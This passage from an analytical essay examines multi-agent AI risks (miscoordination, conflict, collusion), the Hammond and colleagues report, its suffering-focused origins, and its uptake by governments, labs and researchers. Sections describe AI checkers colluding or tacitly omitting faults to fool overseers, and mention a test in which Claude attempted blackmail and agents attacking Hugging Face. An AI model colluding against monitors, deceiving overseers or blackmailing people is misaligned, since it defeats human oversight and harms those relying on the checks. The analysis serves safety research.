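Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as agents improve and find deals that leave everybody better off. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which they think may get worse.

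Intelligence isn't always enough to reach a deal that would benefit both sides, as the used-car market shows. Suppose half the cars are good, and a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer. A bad car is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000, so the owners of good cars won't sell, and each misses a deal that would have created $2,000 of value. A cleverer sales agent can't fix this by describing the car more persuasively, because the owner of a bad car could use the same agent.

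It would help if owners could prove how good their cars are, because those with the best cars would do so. Buyers would then think less of the remaining cars, so the owners of the next best would have reason to prove their quality too, and eventually buyers would take silence as a sign of a bad car. Human sellers can pay for an inspection, but AI agents may have cheaper methods, such as letting others read their code.

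The two charitable funds could each use a program, described by Conitzer and Oesterheld, that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if the two programs are identical. If both funds use it, neither gains by switching to another program, but the arrangement fails if the programs differ by a single line. A more robust program cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The 1% chance prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. After about 100 layers on average, one of the simulations cooperates unconditionally, and every program above it copies that choice.

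AI agents may be able to make deals that humans can't. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar, Conitzer argued that researchers often overlook this possibility because they model AI agents on people. However, Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on commitment and transparency as still very much theoretical. Principals would also have to agree to make their agents transparent, even though private information is often an advantage in bargaining. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation without this transparency, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this doesn't help with a nuclear war, which is fought only once.

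AI systems can also use greater skill to coerce others, as Dafoe and colleagues recognised. Experiments have not yet shown whether conflict and collusion get worse as models improve. Stronger models generally managed the simulated lake in GovSim better, and the evidence on collusion is mixed.

Collusion causes harm when bargaining succeeds. If two shops' agents reach the best possible deal for both shops, the shops will charge their customers more. The bargaining objection holds only if everyone affected by a deal has a say in it.

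### Would markets pay for the fixes?

Customers want agents that can talk to other companies' agents, so Hammond and colleagues expect developers to supply tools such as communication protocols, which make agents more useful and bring in revenue. They are less confident that developers will supply tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

Suppose one of ten developers could report its incidents. It would lose 3 units of value by reporting, and each of the ten, including itself, would learn something worth 1. The report would be worth 10 to the group but only 1 to the developer that made it, so the developer doesn't report. This is the same problem as the overfished lake. Testing presents a similar difficulty. Agents from different companies will meet in the real world, so the companies ought to test them together beforehand, but they may be reluctant to share commercially sensitive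 information. An industry agreement might solve either problem, and governments could help to arrange one.

Customers will also pay for agents that harm other people. German petrol stations had good reason to buy software that raised their margins, and an agent good at exploiting other agents could be very valuable to its owner.

Competition to build better models doesn't always help the public either. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) give an example with three companies that predict which of two answers each user needs. 60% of users need answer A and 40% need B. The companies can't tell these users apart, so a single company would give everyone A and be wrong 40% of the time. But with three companies, two offer A and the third offers B, because offering B wins it 40% of the market, while offering A would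 win it only a third. Every user can then find a company with the right answer.

Now suppose better data let the companies divide the users into two equal groups. In one group 60% need B, and in the other 80% need A. A single company would be wrong only 30% of the time. In the first group, the three companies still offer both answers between them. But in the second, all three offer A, because the 20% who need B are a smaller share than the third each company gets by offering A. Those users, 10% of the total, can't get the right answer from anyone, so users as a whole are worse off even though the companies' models have improved.

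Competition still serves users better than a single company would, since 10% of them get a wrong answer instead of 30%. The model is also very simple and assumes that users can tell which company has the right answer for them, though Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of image classification. Hammond and colleagues cite this work to support their claim about aligned agents with similar objectives, but it fits that claim poorly because the companies compete for a fixed number of users, which makes their objectives opposed. The work is better evidence that the public does not necessarily benefit when every company improves its own model.

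### Should alignment come first?

Hammond and colleagues concede that making even one advanced AI system safe is "far from solved", and that problems with several agents are strictly more complex. This is a good argument for working on alignment first. A bargain between two agents that don't serve their principals may be worthless to the principals, however efficient it is for the agents. The attack on Hugging Face also began with individual agents trying to cheat.

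An experiment by Sourbut and colleagues offers some further support. In randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capabilities did. The researchers attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Their measures of alignment include how similar the agents' preferences are to each other, which a developer can't change by making each agent more faithful to its own principal.

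One reply is that companies are deploying agents that deal with each other without waiting for alignment to be solved. Standards and laws for these dealings will take time to develop, so it makes sense to start now. Better alignment can even make some outcomes worse. Two careless agents might have given the charitable funds' money to fighting global warming by mistake, which would have left both funds better off.

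This shows that some people should work on multi-agent problems before others have solved alignment, but not how many. That depends on how likely and how severe the different failures are, which Hammond and colleagues don't estimate. Someone who thinks a single misaligned system could well kill everyone can accept their report's whole argument and still want most of the effort to go into alignment.

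A better reply is that many methods for making a single system safe use several AI systems. As models' work becomes too much for people to read and harder for them to judge, developers will need other models to check it, and those checks fail if the models collude.

### When one AI checks another

In a typical scheme, one model does a task and another checks the result for faults. Other schemes use one model to attack another during training, or to explain how it works internally. Hammond and colleagues note that these schemes tend to depend on the models having different objectives. Similarly, an auditor is useful only if it gains by finding what the company would like to hide.

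Suppose two agents check each other's work every day, and each day's work contains a fault. An agent earns 1 point for reporting the other's fault and loses 3 if the other reports its own. Each therefore loses 2 points a day if both report, and nothing if both stay silent. On any single day an agent does better by reporting, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the public wants the agents to defect by reporting. But if an agent that reports today can expect the other to report every day from then on, it does at least as well by staying silent whenever there is at least a one in three chance of another day. Repetition helps these agents collude, just as it helps fishing fleets keep to a catch limit.

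Much of the research on cooperation could also help AI systems collude. Agents that can read each other's code may find it easier to trust each other, even when one is supposed to check the other's work. Two copies of a model may each reason that the other will make the same choice, which could help them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma but could equally help them deceive an overseer. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that some approaches to AI safety rely on competition between systems, and that researchers can study the same questions with the goal of preventing cooperation.

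One model's check on another's work can also fail without any agreement or communication between them. Suppose people grade the checker by whether its reports match what they would have concluded. The checker may then do best by predicting what a person would expect to see and leaving out anything the other model did that a person couldn't detect, so both models score well.

Shared blind spots have a similar effect. If a checker misses 10% of faults, adding a second one whose mistakes are independent reduces the share that gets past both to 1%. If the second checker is a copy that always makes the same mistakes, the share stays at 10%. An outside observer may find this hard to distinguish from collusion, even though the copies aren't cooperating.

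Some researchers think collusion will be easy to prevent. Hammond and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who argued in 2022 that developers can restrict how the models communicate, or give them different designs, training data and objectives. These precautions seem sensible, and the example of the daily checks suggests also changing which agents check each other. But Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well safety schemes withstand collusion. Such precautions may also be hard to follow when only a few models are capable enough to do the checking. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, relied on a model that was itself a suspect.

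## Is the mainstream case a new argument or the suffering-focused case restated?

The arguments that alignment isn't enough don't depend on any view about astronomical suffering. Someone who has never heard of s-risks can still worry about AI systems that collude against their overseers. But many of the problems in the mainstream case resemble those in Clifton's agenda, and some of the same people worked on both. The appeal to general welfare and safety could be a separate reason to study AI conflict or a more widely acceptable way of stating the old one.

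This table compares the three main documents on four points:

| | Clifton's agenda | Dafoe and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm feared** | Suffering on an astronomical scale, especially from threats | Joint gains that people and machines miss | Anything from overbooked restaurants to military escalation |
| **Moral premise needed** | Preventing the worst suffering deserves special priority | It is good when agents improve their joint welfare | It is worth preventing serious harm from AI systems |
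| **Agents in view** | Very powerful AI systems, and people who use them | People, machines and organisations | Advanced, autonomous AI agents |
| **Research ranked first** | Credible commitment, peaceful bargaining and defences against threats | Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions | No overall ranking |

Almost anyone who accepts Clifton's premise will accept the other two, but the reverse isn't true. The mainstream arguments are new in that they start from premises far more people share. They also support a weaker conclusion. If preventing the worst suffering matters more than almost anything else, and threats between AI systems are among its most likely causes, then research on those threats should come before most other work. If joint welfare is good, then cooperation deserves some research but not necessarily priority, because curing diseases and aligning AI systems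 also improve welfare.

The Center on Long-Term Risk made both arguments in a March 2021 overview of its recent research. In the same post, it called more cooperative AI valuable to everybody and named the 2020 agenda as work with other motives. The Center argued that conflict would matter even to people who give suffering no special weight, because it could be an existential catastrophe, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. But it conceded that preventing catastrophic conflict was "more clearly important by downside-focused lights", meaning on views that prioritise avoiding the worst outcomes.

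### Where threats, bargaining, commitment and spite went

Threats were the main danger in Clifton's agenda. Dafoe and colleagues treated coercion as a possible side effect of making agents better at cooperating. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as the last of three main instances of conflict, after social dilemmas and military uses, and give them one paragraph in their discussion of conflict.

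Bargaining also gets one paragraph, in the section on information asymmetries. It mainly argues that better AI may not prevent failed bargains, because they result from incentives, not a lack of ability. The Center on Long-Term Risk had argued much the same in its 2021 post. Besides private information and commitment problems, it warned that agents might mistake an innocent event for an attack, as when a Soviet warning system reported a nuclear launch that had not happened. Agents that serve their principals faithfully could still have all of these problems. Only not caring about reaching agreement, or wishing to harm, might count as an alignment failure.

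Commitment, one of the seven risk factors, gets the most space, at about three of the 2025 report's 48 pages of main text. Those pages return to threats and also cover commitment races. Hammond and colleagues illustrate commitment with Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Such a system makes the threat of retaliation believable because nobody can easily call it off, but that also makes a false alarm far more dangerous. They also cite a 2003 case in which an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board, after operators who had a minute to override the system chose to trust it.

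The 2025 report says little about spite. It lists "spitefulness towards out-groups" last among seven traits, including vengefulness and dishonesty, that evolution may have favoured in humans and competitive training might favour in AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk had offered four explanations of how a taste for harming others could evolve: it might help an agent punish those who misbehave, show that it will accept heavy losses to win a dispute, get ahead of unrelated rivals, or help its group against outsiders. The Center also asked how AI systems could come to want to harm others specifically in ways that cause vast losses of welfare. The 2025 report's section on selection pressures doesn't address that question.

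Surrogate goals are harmless stand-ins that draw threats away from what an agent actually values, and the idea survives in a more general form. Caspar Oesterheld, who developed it at the Center with Tobias Baumann, later generalized it into a theory of *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off as they would have been under their default strategies. The theory doesn't require an estimate of how likely conflict is, but it does require the agents to be transparent to each other. Hammond and colleagues briefly mention it as a way to improve outcomes when motives are mixed. In this general form, the theory has no special connection with suffering.

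### Shared authors and separate origins

People who had worked on the suffering-focused case helped write these passages. According to the 2025 report's list of author roles, Clifton co-led the section on conflict and contributed to those on information asymmetries, selection pressures, and commitment and trust. These are the four sections that cover threats, bargaining, spite and commitment. Oesterheld, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, co-led the section on commitment and trust.

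This makes it likely that some of the material came from the Center's research, but the report as a whole doesn't restate the Center's case. Clifton co-led the conflict section with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who both co-wrote the 2020 agenda, and most of the other sections have little to do with threats. Hammond and colleagues also say that being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation organised the report after early discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which may help explain its emphasis on safety.

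Shared reading could also explain some of the overlap. The Center's 2021 post, the 2020 agenda and the 2025 report all cite a 2006 article by the political scientist Robert Powell, which explains war as a commitment problem. Anyone who applies that literature to AI will probably consider credible promises and threats, whatever they believe about suffering.

The 2020 agenda is more plausibly independent of the suffering-focused case. Dafoe and his seven colleagues came mostly from machine learning, and their August 2019 draft predates Clifton's agenda. Two of them, Leibo and Thore Graepel, had published research in 2017 on how learning agents behave in social dilemmas, so they had a professional reason to be interested in cooperation before either agenda existed.

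The paper's reference list includes ARCHES but not Clifton's agenda or the work on surrogate goals, and its acknowledgements don't mention Clifton. This isn't conclusive. The date of a draft doesn't show what was in it, and the earliest text the paper reproduces is a workshop statement that its authors circulated from June 2020, when Clifton's agenda was already public. People can also influence each other without citing each other. But nothing in the paper suggests that its authors began with s-risks and then looked for a more popular justification.

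The agenda seems to have developed independently of the suffering-focused case, but both came out of a wider community concerned with the far future. Dafoe's centre was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the agenda's acknowledgements thank Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Andrew Critch, all known for their work on existential risk.

### What each side would fund

This history could mean that people with different values have found the same problem, which is good news for anyone who wants it solved. It could also mean that they agree only on a label and would disagree once they had to rank projects. Similarly, a pacifist and a treasury official might both oppose a war, one because it kills people and the other because it costs money, but they would disagree about a plan to fight it more cheaply.

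Some projects are relevant to both the mainstream and the suffering-focused case. The Center on Long-Term Risk described one by Stastny and colleagues on what happens when agents trained separately have to agree. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 3 if they go together to the concert he or she prefers, 2 if they go together to the other one, and 0 if they go to different concerts. Two agents that learn the game together might settle on one composer, for an average of 2.5, while another pair might settle on the other. If each composer is equally likely and we match one agent from each pair, the two go to different concerts half the time and their average falls to 1.25.

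Stastny and colleagues found that several learning algorithms often fail to cooperate in games like this, although they do cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Only one cooperative outcome stands out in that game, so agents that have never interacted can still expect the same outcome. As a partial remedy, the researchers had agents learn several ways of dividing the gains and then follow a protocol for choosing between them.

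Both sides have good reason to fund this research, because agents from different companies will meet without having trained together. Someone interested in joint welfare will want to prevent lost deals, and someone worried about s-risks will want to prevent incompatible demands that could end with one agent carrying out a threat. Hammond and colleagues cite the research in discussing how conflict can arise because several reasonable agreements are available.

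The Center on Long-Term Risk also wanted to find ways to stop an otherwise misaligned AI system from wanting to harm others, so that a failure of alignment would be less terrible. Someone who cares mainly about human survival may see this as a minor improvement to a catastrophe.

A made-up example shows how the rankings diverge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a powerful AI system turns out misaligned, and that 1% of misaligned systems would deliberately cause vast suffering. An alignment project would cut the chance of misalignment to 19%. A project on harmful preferences would leave that chance at 20% but halve the share of misaligned systems that cause vast suffering, to 0.5%. The alignment project does about ten times as much good if vast suffering is twice as bad as other outcomes of misalignment, but the project on harmful preferences does about nine times as much good if vast suffering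 is 1,000 times as bad. The two projects are equally valuable if it is about 12 times as bad.

The disagreement is therefore partly a matter of degree, and it depends on probabilities as well as ethics. Some related work appeals to both sides. Hammond and colleagues suggest changing training data and methods to reduce traits such as vengefulness, but their aim is to make agents cooperate better, and they don't single out agents whose alignment has failed. The Center wrote in 2021 that very little technical work elsewhere tried to prevent misalignment that leads to great suffering, and it expected this to continue.

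The two sides also differ on whether the work can wait. One argument for waiting is that people with aligned and very capable AI assistants would be better placed than we are to solve cooperation problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk replied that alignment might fail before such assistants exist, and that it would still be important to avoid the worst outcomes. That reply is weak for somebody who thinks early misalignment would simply kill everyone. The Center had other replies that should persuade both sides, such as that AI systems might have to deal with each other in competitive, fast-moving situations that leave little time to work out how to cooperate.

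The charge that a broad label hides different priorities is therefore fair. Hammond and colleagues list about 40 research directions without ranking them overall, so two funders could both endorse their report and never support the same project. There is little evidence that the label was meant to mislead, since the Center stated its motives openly.

### How the first funder described itself

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first funder, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, described its work too generally to reveal whether it was focused on suffering. The center was a Swiss nonprofit separate from the Center on Long-Term Risk. In a statement published with the foundation's announcement in 2021, it said that it focused on research into "how to improve the quality of life of future generations". It didn't mention suffering, conflict or existential risk. A suffering-focused funder could have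 written this, since it concerns how good future lives are rather than how many there will be, but so could almost anyone who cares about the future.

The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures. The topic page *Macroscopic Ventures* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes it as a nonprofit that aims to reduce "existential risks from conflict", reduce catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improve AI welfare. The page gives cooperative AI as an example of work on conflict, and lists the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation as past grantees. The funder may not have written the page, so it is weaker evidence of how the funder sees itself than the 2021 statement.

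If the description is accurate, the funder's stated aims have become more specific, with conflict at the top. If it had been replacing talk of conflict with talk of general welfare, we would expect roughly the opposite. Conflict and malevolence are also two of the three sources of s-risks that the Center on Long-Term Risk named, and an interest in AI welfare fits a concern about suffering in minds of any kind. But someone who feared that a war or a dictator could ruin humanity's future might choose the same priorities, and "existential risk" is the more mainstream term. Funding both organisations is consistent with either motive.

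## Which governments, laboratories and researchers have adopted the categories?

The 2025 report might also have influenced people other than funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted it to give researchers a foundation for further work and policymakers a basis for dealing with multi-agent risks. The words "miscoordination", "conflict" and "collusion" have since appeared in several documents on AI safety, but that may be very weak evidence of influence, since a civil servant could cite the report in a footnote without giving it any further thought.

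It helps to separate three grades of uptake:

- *Citing*: a document refers to the 2025 report.
- *Using*: its writers describe or sort failures as miscoordination, conflict and collusion.
- *Changing*: somebody alters a test, a rule or a research plan because of those categories.

The hardest kind of adoption to establish is a change in practice caused by the report. Companies began deploying far more agents at about the time it came out, so a regulator who had never heard of it would still have had good reason to think about how agents interact. Better evidence would be a regulator who cites the report as a reason for a change, or a new test that makes sense only in the report's terms, such as one that treats agents with the same objective differently from agents with conflicting objectives. A citation count can't provide this evidence because it counts a passing mention the same as a new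 safety test.

### Governments and expert bodies

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed on 8 May, 11 weeks after the 2025 report, and cites it twice. One citation supports a passage on testing. A self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among humans may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because they don't behave exactly as humans do. Researchers should therefore look for such failures through theory, simulation and field tests. The other is for work on how idealised agents would reason about morality and games. Neither point depends on distinguishing miscoordination from conflict or collusion, so these citations don't amount to adopting the categories.

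A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from governments, universities and AI companies. A new section on trustworthy interaction between agents cites the 2025 report and names all three failures. The contributors say that developers don't currently train agents built on language models to deal with competitors or adversaries. Researchers have made progress with other kinds of multi-agent system, but nobody has yet applied their techniques to the most advanced models.

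The new section separates teams of agents that serve one user from agents that serve different users. For the teams, it recommends safe delegation, reliable communication and protection against cascading failures. It mentions miscoordination, conflict and collusion only in connection with strategic or competitive dealings, although Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as a failure among agents with the same objective. The contributors seem to have borrowed the labels without the definitions. This still counts as adopting the categories, but somebody who planned research from the section might look for miscoordination mainly among rivals.

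Adding a section to a list of research priorities is arguably a change in research plans, but the 2025 report probably supplied vocabulary for a section that the spread of agents would have prompted anyway. The contributors attribute the section to the growing use of agents, both in teams and on behalf of people with different interests. The passage about self-driving cars also survived almost word for word, with adversarial attacks added to the recommended methods.

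The 2026 Consensus has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which includes "multi-agent stability" among its ten principles. The companion report credits the Cooperative AI Foundation with identifying the three failures, but defines the principle in terms of coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. It advises developers to set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and companies that deploy agents to test how those agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety tests. This advice is sensible, but a company could follow all of it without asking whether its agents' objectives coincide or clash, the question the taxonomy starts from.

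Government bodies have put a similar emphasis on cascades, according to the 2026 Consensus:

- In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its AI centre asked for information on the security of agents, and treated multi-agent threats as a distinct area of risk.
- Several countries' cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance that warns of emergent behaviour and cascading failures.
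- Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned that coordination between agents can have unpredictable outcomes and effects that cascade through a system.
- A Chinese standards committee, TC260, listed "cascading hallucination propagation, conflict deadlock, and resource overload".

These descriptions resemble two of the 2025 report's risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, more than its three failure modes. Even the Chinese phrase "conflict deadlock" seems to mean agents that block each other, which can happen to agents on the same team. Governments have become interested in the topic but mostly describe it in their own words.

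A practical reason for this is that cascades suit the kind of rule regulators already know how to write. A regulator can tell a company to stop a fault in one of its agents from spreading to the rest. It is much harder to tell a company to reach better bargains with another company's agent, since neither company controls the outcome. A request for information is also far from a rule, because it only collects the views of companies and researchers.

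The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, warns of coordination failures and conflict between agents. These terms overlap with the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues, but they are too common to show that the report took them from there. The report also says that evidence from deployed systems is limited, which was fair in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

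Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources supported *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The institute summed up its message in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Hammond and colleagues make the same point. But the Australian report is for organisations that control every agent in the system, so it largely excludes disputes between different organisations' agents.

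*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that work across organisational boundaries and concentrates on failures that need at least two agents. It too is meant for organisations, and it doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. Neither document would cover the haggling between Claude agents over the folding bike.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also took part in the consultation on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and argued for including multi-agent risks, according to Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*. The Code requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to keep assessing and reducing those risks after release, according to the 2026 Consensus. That duty is broad enough to cover harms that arise only when agents interact, but it applies to every kind of systemic risk, so it doesn't show whether the Foundation's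 arguments had any effect.

### Laboratories

In 2025 Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva, three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote an essay on what interacting agents could mean for peace and security. They said that AI laboratories did not yet routinely consider risks from interactions between agents. Laboratories trained models to refuse harmful requests, checked agents' planned actions and monitored agents in use, but they generally did this for their own agents one at a time. The researchers blamed this partly on the difficulty of testing different companies' agents together, since no framework required companies to supply their agents for such tests or made it easy to do so.

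The researchers proposed neutral test environments where agents from several providers could interact. They suggested that the International Telecommunication Union, the network of government AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help organise them. A neutral host might ease companies' worries about sharing commercially sensitive information.

By July 2026 there was more to report. The 2026 Consensus describes several companies' work under its principle of multi-agent stability:

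- Anthropic's system for managing agents limits how many times they can delegate a task onwards and how many can run at once. It also keeps the context of agents working under a common lead separate.
- Microsoft tested interactions at scale and found risks that arise only in networks, such as malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent and attacks that pass through agents without their noticing.
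- The Chinese company Tencent runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel, the core of the software that controls a computer, so that a failure in one can't spread to others on the same machine.
- OpenAI told the American consultation that incidents might result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" and not from one obvious breach.

A limit on delegation shows how such measures work. In the earlier example of a detail that can get lost as agents pass work on, allowing three handovers instead of ten would raise the detail's chance of surviving from about 60% to about 86%. The limit reduces network effects, one of the report's risk factors, without anyone needing to know which of the three failures would have followed.

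Google DeepMind's work on *AI Agent Traps*, also described in the 2026 Consensus, comes closer to the taxonomy. It covers traps that affect whole populations of agents. Some make agents overwhelm a shared resource, much as AI assistants might overbook a town's restaurants. Others set off a self-reinforcing reaction or lead agents to coordinate without communicating, which resembles tacit collusion. But an attacker sets these traps, and the taxonomy also covers harm that occurs without an attacker.

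Most of these measures suit a company that runs all the agents. They could reduce miscoordination and make some kinds of collusion harder, although the agents in OpenAI's July test were also supposed to be isolated from one another. They would do little to stop a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from missing a good deal, or two agents from threatening each other. The 2026 Consensus doesn't describe any of them as a test for either problem. Anthropic's experiments with trading agents are more relevant to conflict because the agents had different principals, but Anthropic supplied the agents on both sides.

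The companies' measures therefore show attention to interacting agents but are poor evidence that anybody adopted the categories. A company has other reasons to limit how many agents run at once, including cost, ordinary computer security and, since July 2026, the example of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Where experts rank multi-agent risks

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) appears to have added a "multi-agent risks" group, whose definition mentions conflict and collusion, to its AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks collected from other people's lists. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) described 23 groups, covering more than 700 risks from 43 sources. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* later described 24 groups, covering more than 1,700 risks from 74 sources.

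In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the repository's 24 groups, so the experts had to judge multi-agent risks separately from everything else, which the old list would not have required. The change to the classification thus changed a later study, which is close to the highest grade of uptake. We can't tell how much of the credit belongs to Hammond and colleagues, because the repository's staff added 31 sources between the two versions and other researchers had also begun to write about interacting agents.

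The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts estimated how bad each risk would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Multi-agent risks were not among the five they rated worst, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

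Even if companies and governments took practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts on average still put the chance of a catastrophe above 5% for each of the 24. Only five risks were above 10% in that scenario. Multi-agent risks were not among them, so the average for multi-agent risks must lie between 5% and 10%.

A "catastrophe" here could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. SIPRI's researchers say that the flash crash of 2010 cost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Taken literally, that is ten times the financial threshold, although share prices recovered most of the loss the same day. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind. Some of the probability that experts gave to multi-agent catastrophes may therefore reflect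 fear of expensive accidents rather than mass deaths.

One of the five worst risks, "competitive dynamics", is itself a failure to cooperate, in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so release unsafe systems. If they would all prefer a slower race, the result is off the Pareto frontier and fits the 2025 report's broad idea of conflict. But the parties are mainly companies and governments, not AI agents. Experts seem more worried about people failing to cooperate over AI than about AI systems failing to cooperate with each other.

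The ranking is also of limited use to anyone who came to the subject through s-risks. The severity scale did not directly include harm to animals or AI systems. Saeri and colleagues also asked about AI welfare, but left it out of their main comparison because experts found the scale hard to apply. The survey's five-year horizon is also short for assessing suffering on a cosmic scale. The survey ranks multi-agent risks among fairly near and mostly human harms, which are the harms the mainstream case is based on.

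Researchers who study agents directly have adopted parts of the taxonomy. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts the standard tests that researchers use to compare agents' safety. It gives multi-agent risks their own class and cites the seven risk factors. It contrasts miscoordination with collusion, but its short list of multi-agent failures has no separate entry for conflict. It also uses "collusion" for agents that work together to get around the safety limits on each of them. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not two pricing programs that keep petrol expensive, since neither program is evading a safety limit.

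The emphasis on safety limits is understandable in a classification of safety tests. But if test designers think of collusion only as rule-breaking, they won't look for agents that harm customers while obeying every rule they were given.

*Worse Together* (2026), a paper on teams whose agents work for different users, refers to miscoordination and conflict and cites Hammond and colleagues for the claim that these failures "carry a chance of catastrophic risk". Hammond and colleagues don't estimate how likely that is, so readers can't judge from the citation how worried to be.

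*Worse Together* shows that giving each user a separate agent can itself make a group do worse. The risk arises in ordinary tasks, such as when several people's agents share a computing cluster, queue to merge changes into the same program, or add food to one group order. A lead agent that assigns the work could help, but the study points out that nobody appoints one when a group of agents forms by itself. The study also mentions another incident in 2026, in which a swarm of agents took over a public wiki.

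### Insiders and outsiders

The 2025 report had many authors, and some of this uptake involves them. Their use of its terms doesn't show that the categories have persuaded anyone else.

Adam Gleave, a co-author of the report, contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, and Alan Chan, another co-author, contributed to the 2026 edition. Two people among more than 100 couldn't have imposed a section on the others, though either could have suggested a citation. At least four of the report's authors were among the 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, or about 1.5%. That is too few to change the average much, so the survey mostly reflects the views of people who didn't write the report. It also shows the least support for the categories of any document discussed here.

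The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for SIPRI's study to raise awareness among diplomats who deal with international security and to help design a possible larger project. The resulting essay covers all three failures in substance. In its example of miscoordination, agents that run a laboratory fail to agree on safety procedures and release a dangerous pathogen. In its example of conflict, one state's agents attack a network that another state's agents defend. Each side learns that aggression works, and the exchange escalates until it does damage outside the network.

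The essay is weaker on collusion. SIPRI's researchers warn that agents interacting at scale might start to collude and deceive people. They mention a test in which Claude tried to blackmail company officials, but they present this as behaviour by a single agent, so it is evidence about alignment, not collusion. They also cite an experiment in which groups of language models developed shared conventions without central coordination. This is more relevant because agents need some way to coordinate before they can collude, but most conventions are harmless.

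The study reached the audience the Foundation had in mind. In October 2025 SIPRI held a public discussion of the essay. Two of the three speakers listed in SIPRI's *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*, Chan and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the 2025 report. In February 2026, according to SIPRI, Boulanin joined a panel on agents and international security at a summit in Spain on military uses of AI. The Foundation has therefore brought the subject to diplomats, but this doesn't show that they would have asked for it.

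The SIPRI study is also the clearest case of research planned because somebody wanted multi-agent risks studied. In that sense, it meets the test of a changed research plan. It is still weak evidence of adoption, because the organisation that published the categories also funded the study.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify as an insider or an outsider. Most of the 2020 agenda's authors worked there, so the company helped to create the field rather than adopting it from outside. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that Thore Graepel, one of the agenda's authors, joined its board in October 2025. DeepMind researchers who publish on populations of agents may well be continuing their own work rather than responding to the 2025 report.

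The field was attracting people before the report existed, according to the Foundation's own figures. In 2024 it received 150 applications for its PhD fellowships and chose 16 fellows. It also ran a contest at the NeurIPS conference, which drew 878 submissions from 197 participants. The number of participants is a better measure of interest, because they submitted more than four entries each on average. Of those who attended its summer school, 74% said that it made them more interested in a career in cooperative AI, although people who apply to such a school are presumably interested already.

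Tilli, an associate director at the Foundation, writes that most of its work takes years to have a measurable effect, so the impact report deals mainly with activities. These figures also all predate the 2025 report. They may reflect the appeal of the 2020 agenda's case for cooperation, but they can't reflect a response to the taxonomy of risks.

Since then, the Cooperative AI Foundation has appointed another group of PhD fellows and completed its first fellowship programme in Africa. Its recent publications deal more directly with practical governance. In late August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, it published lessons from recent multi-agent incidents, and a week later it published a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI. If a regulator adopted one of those thresholds and credited the memo, that would be much better evidence of influence than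 another citation.

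## How much has funding changed, and did the reframing cause it?

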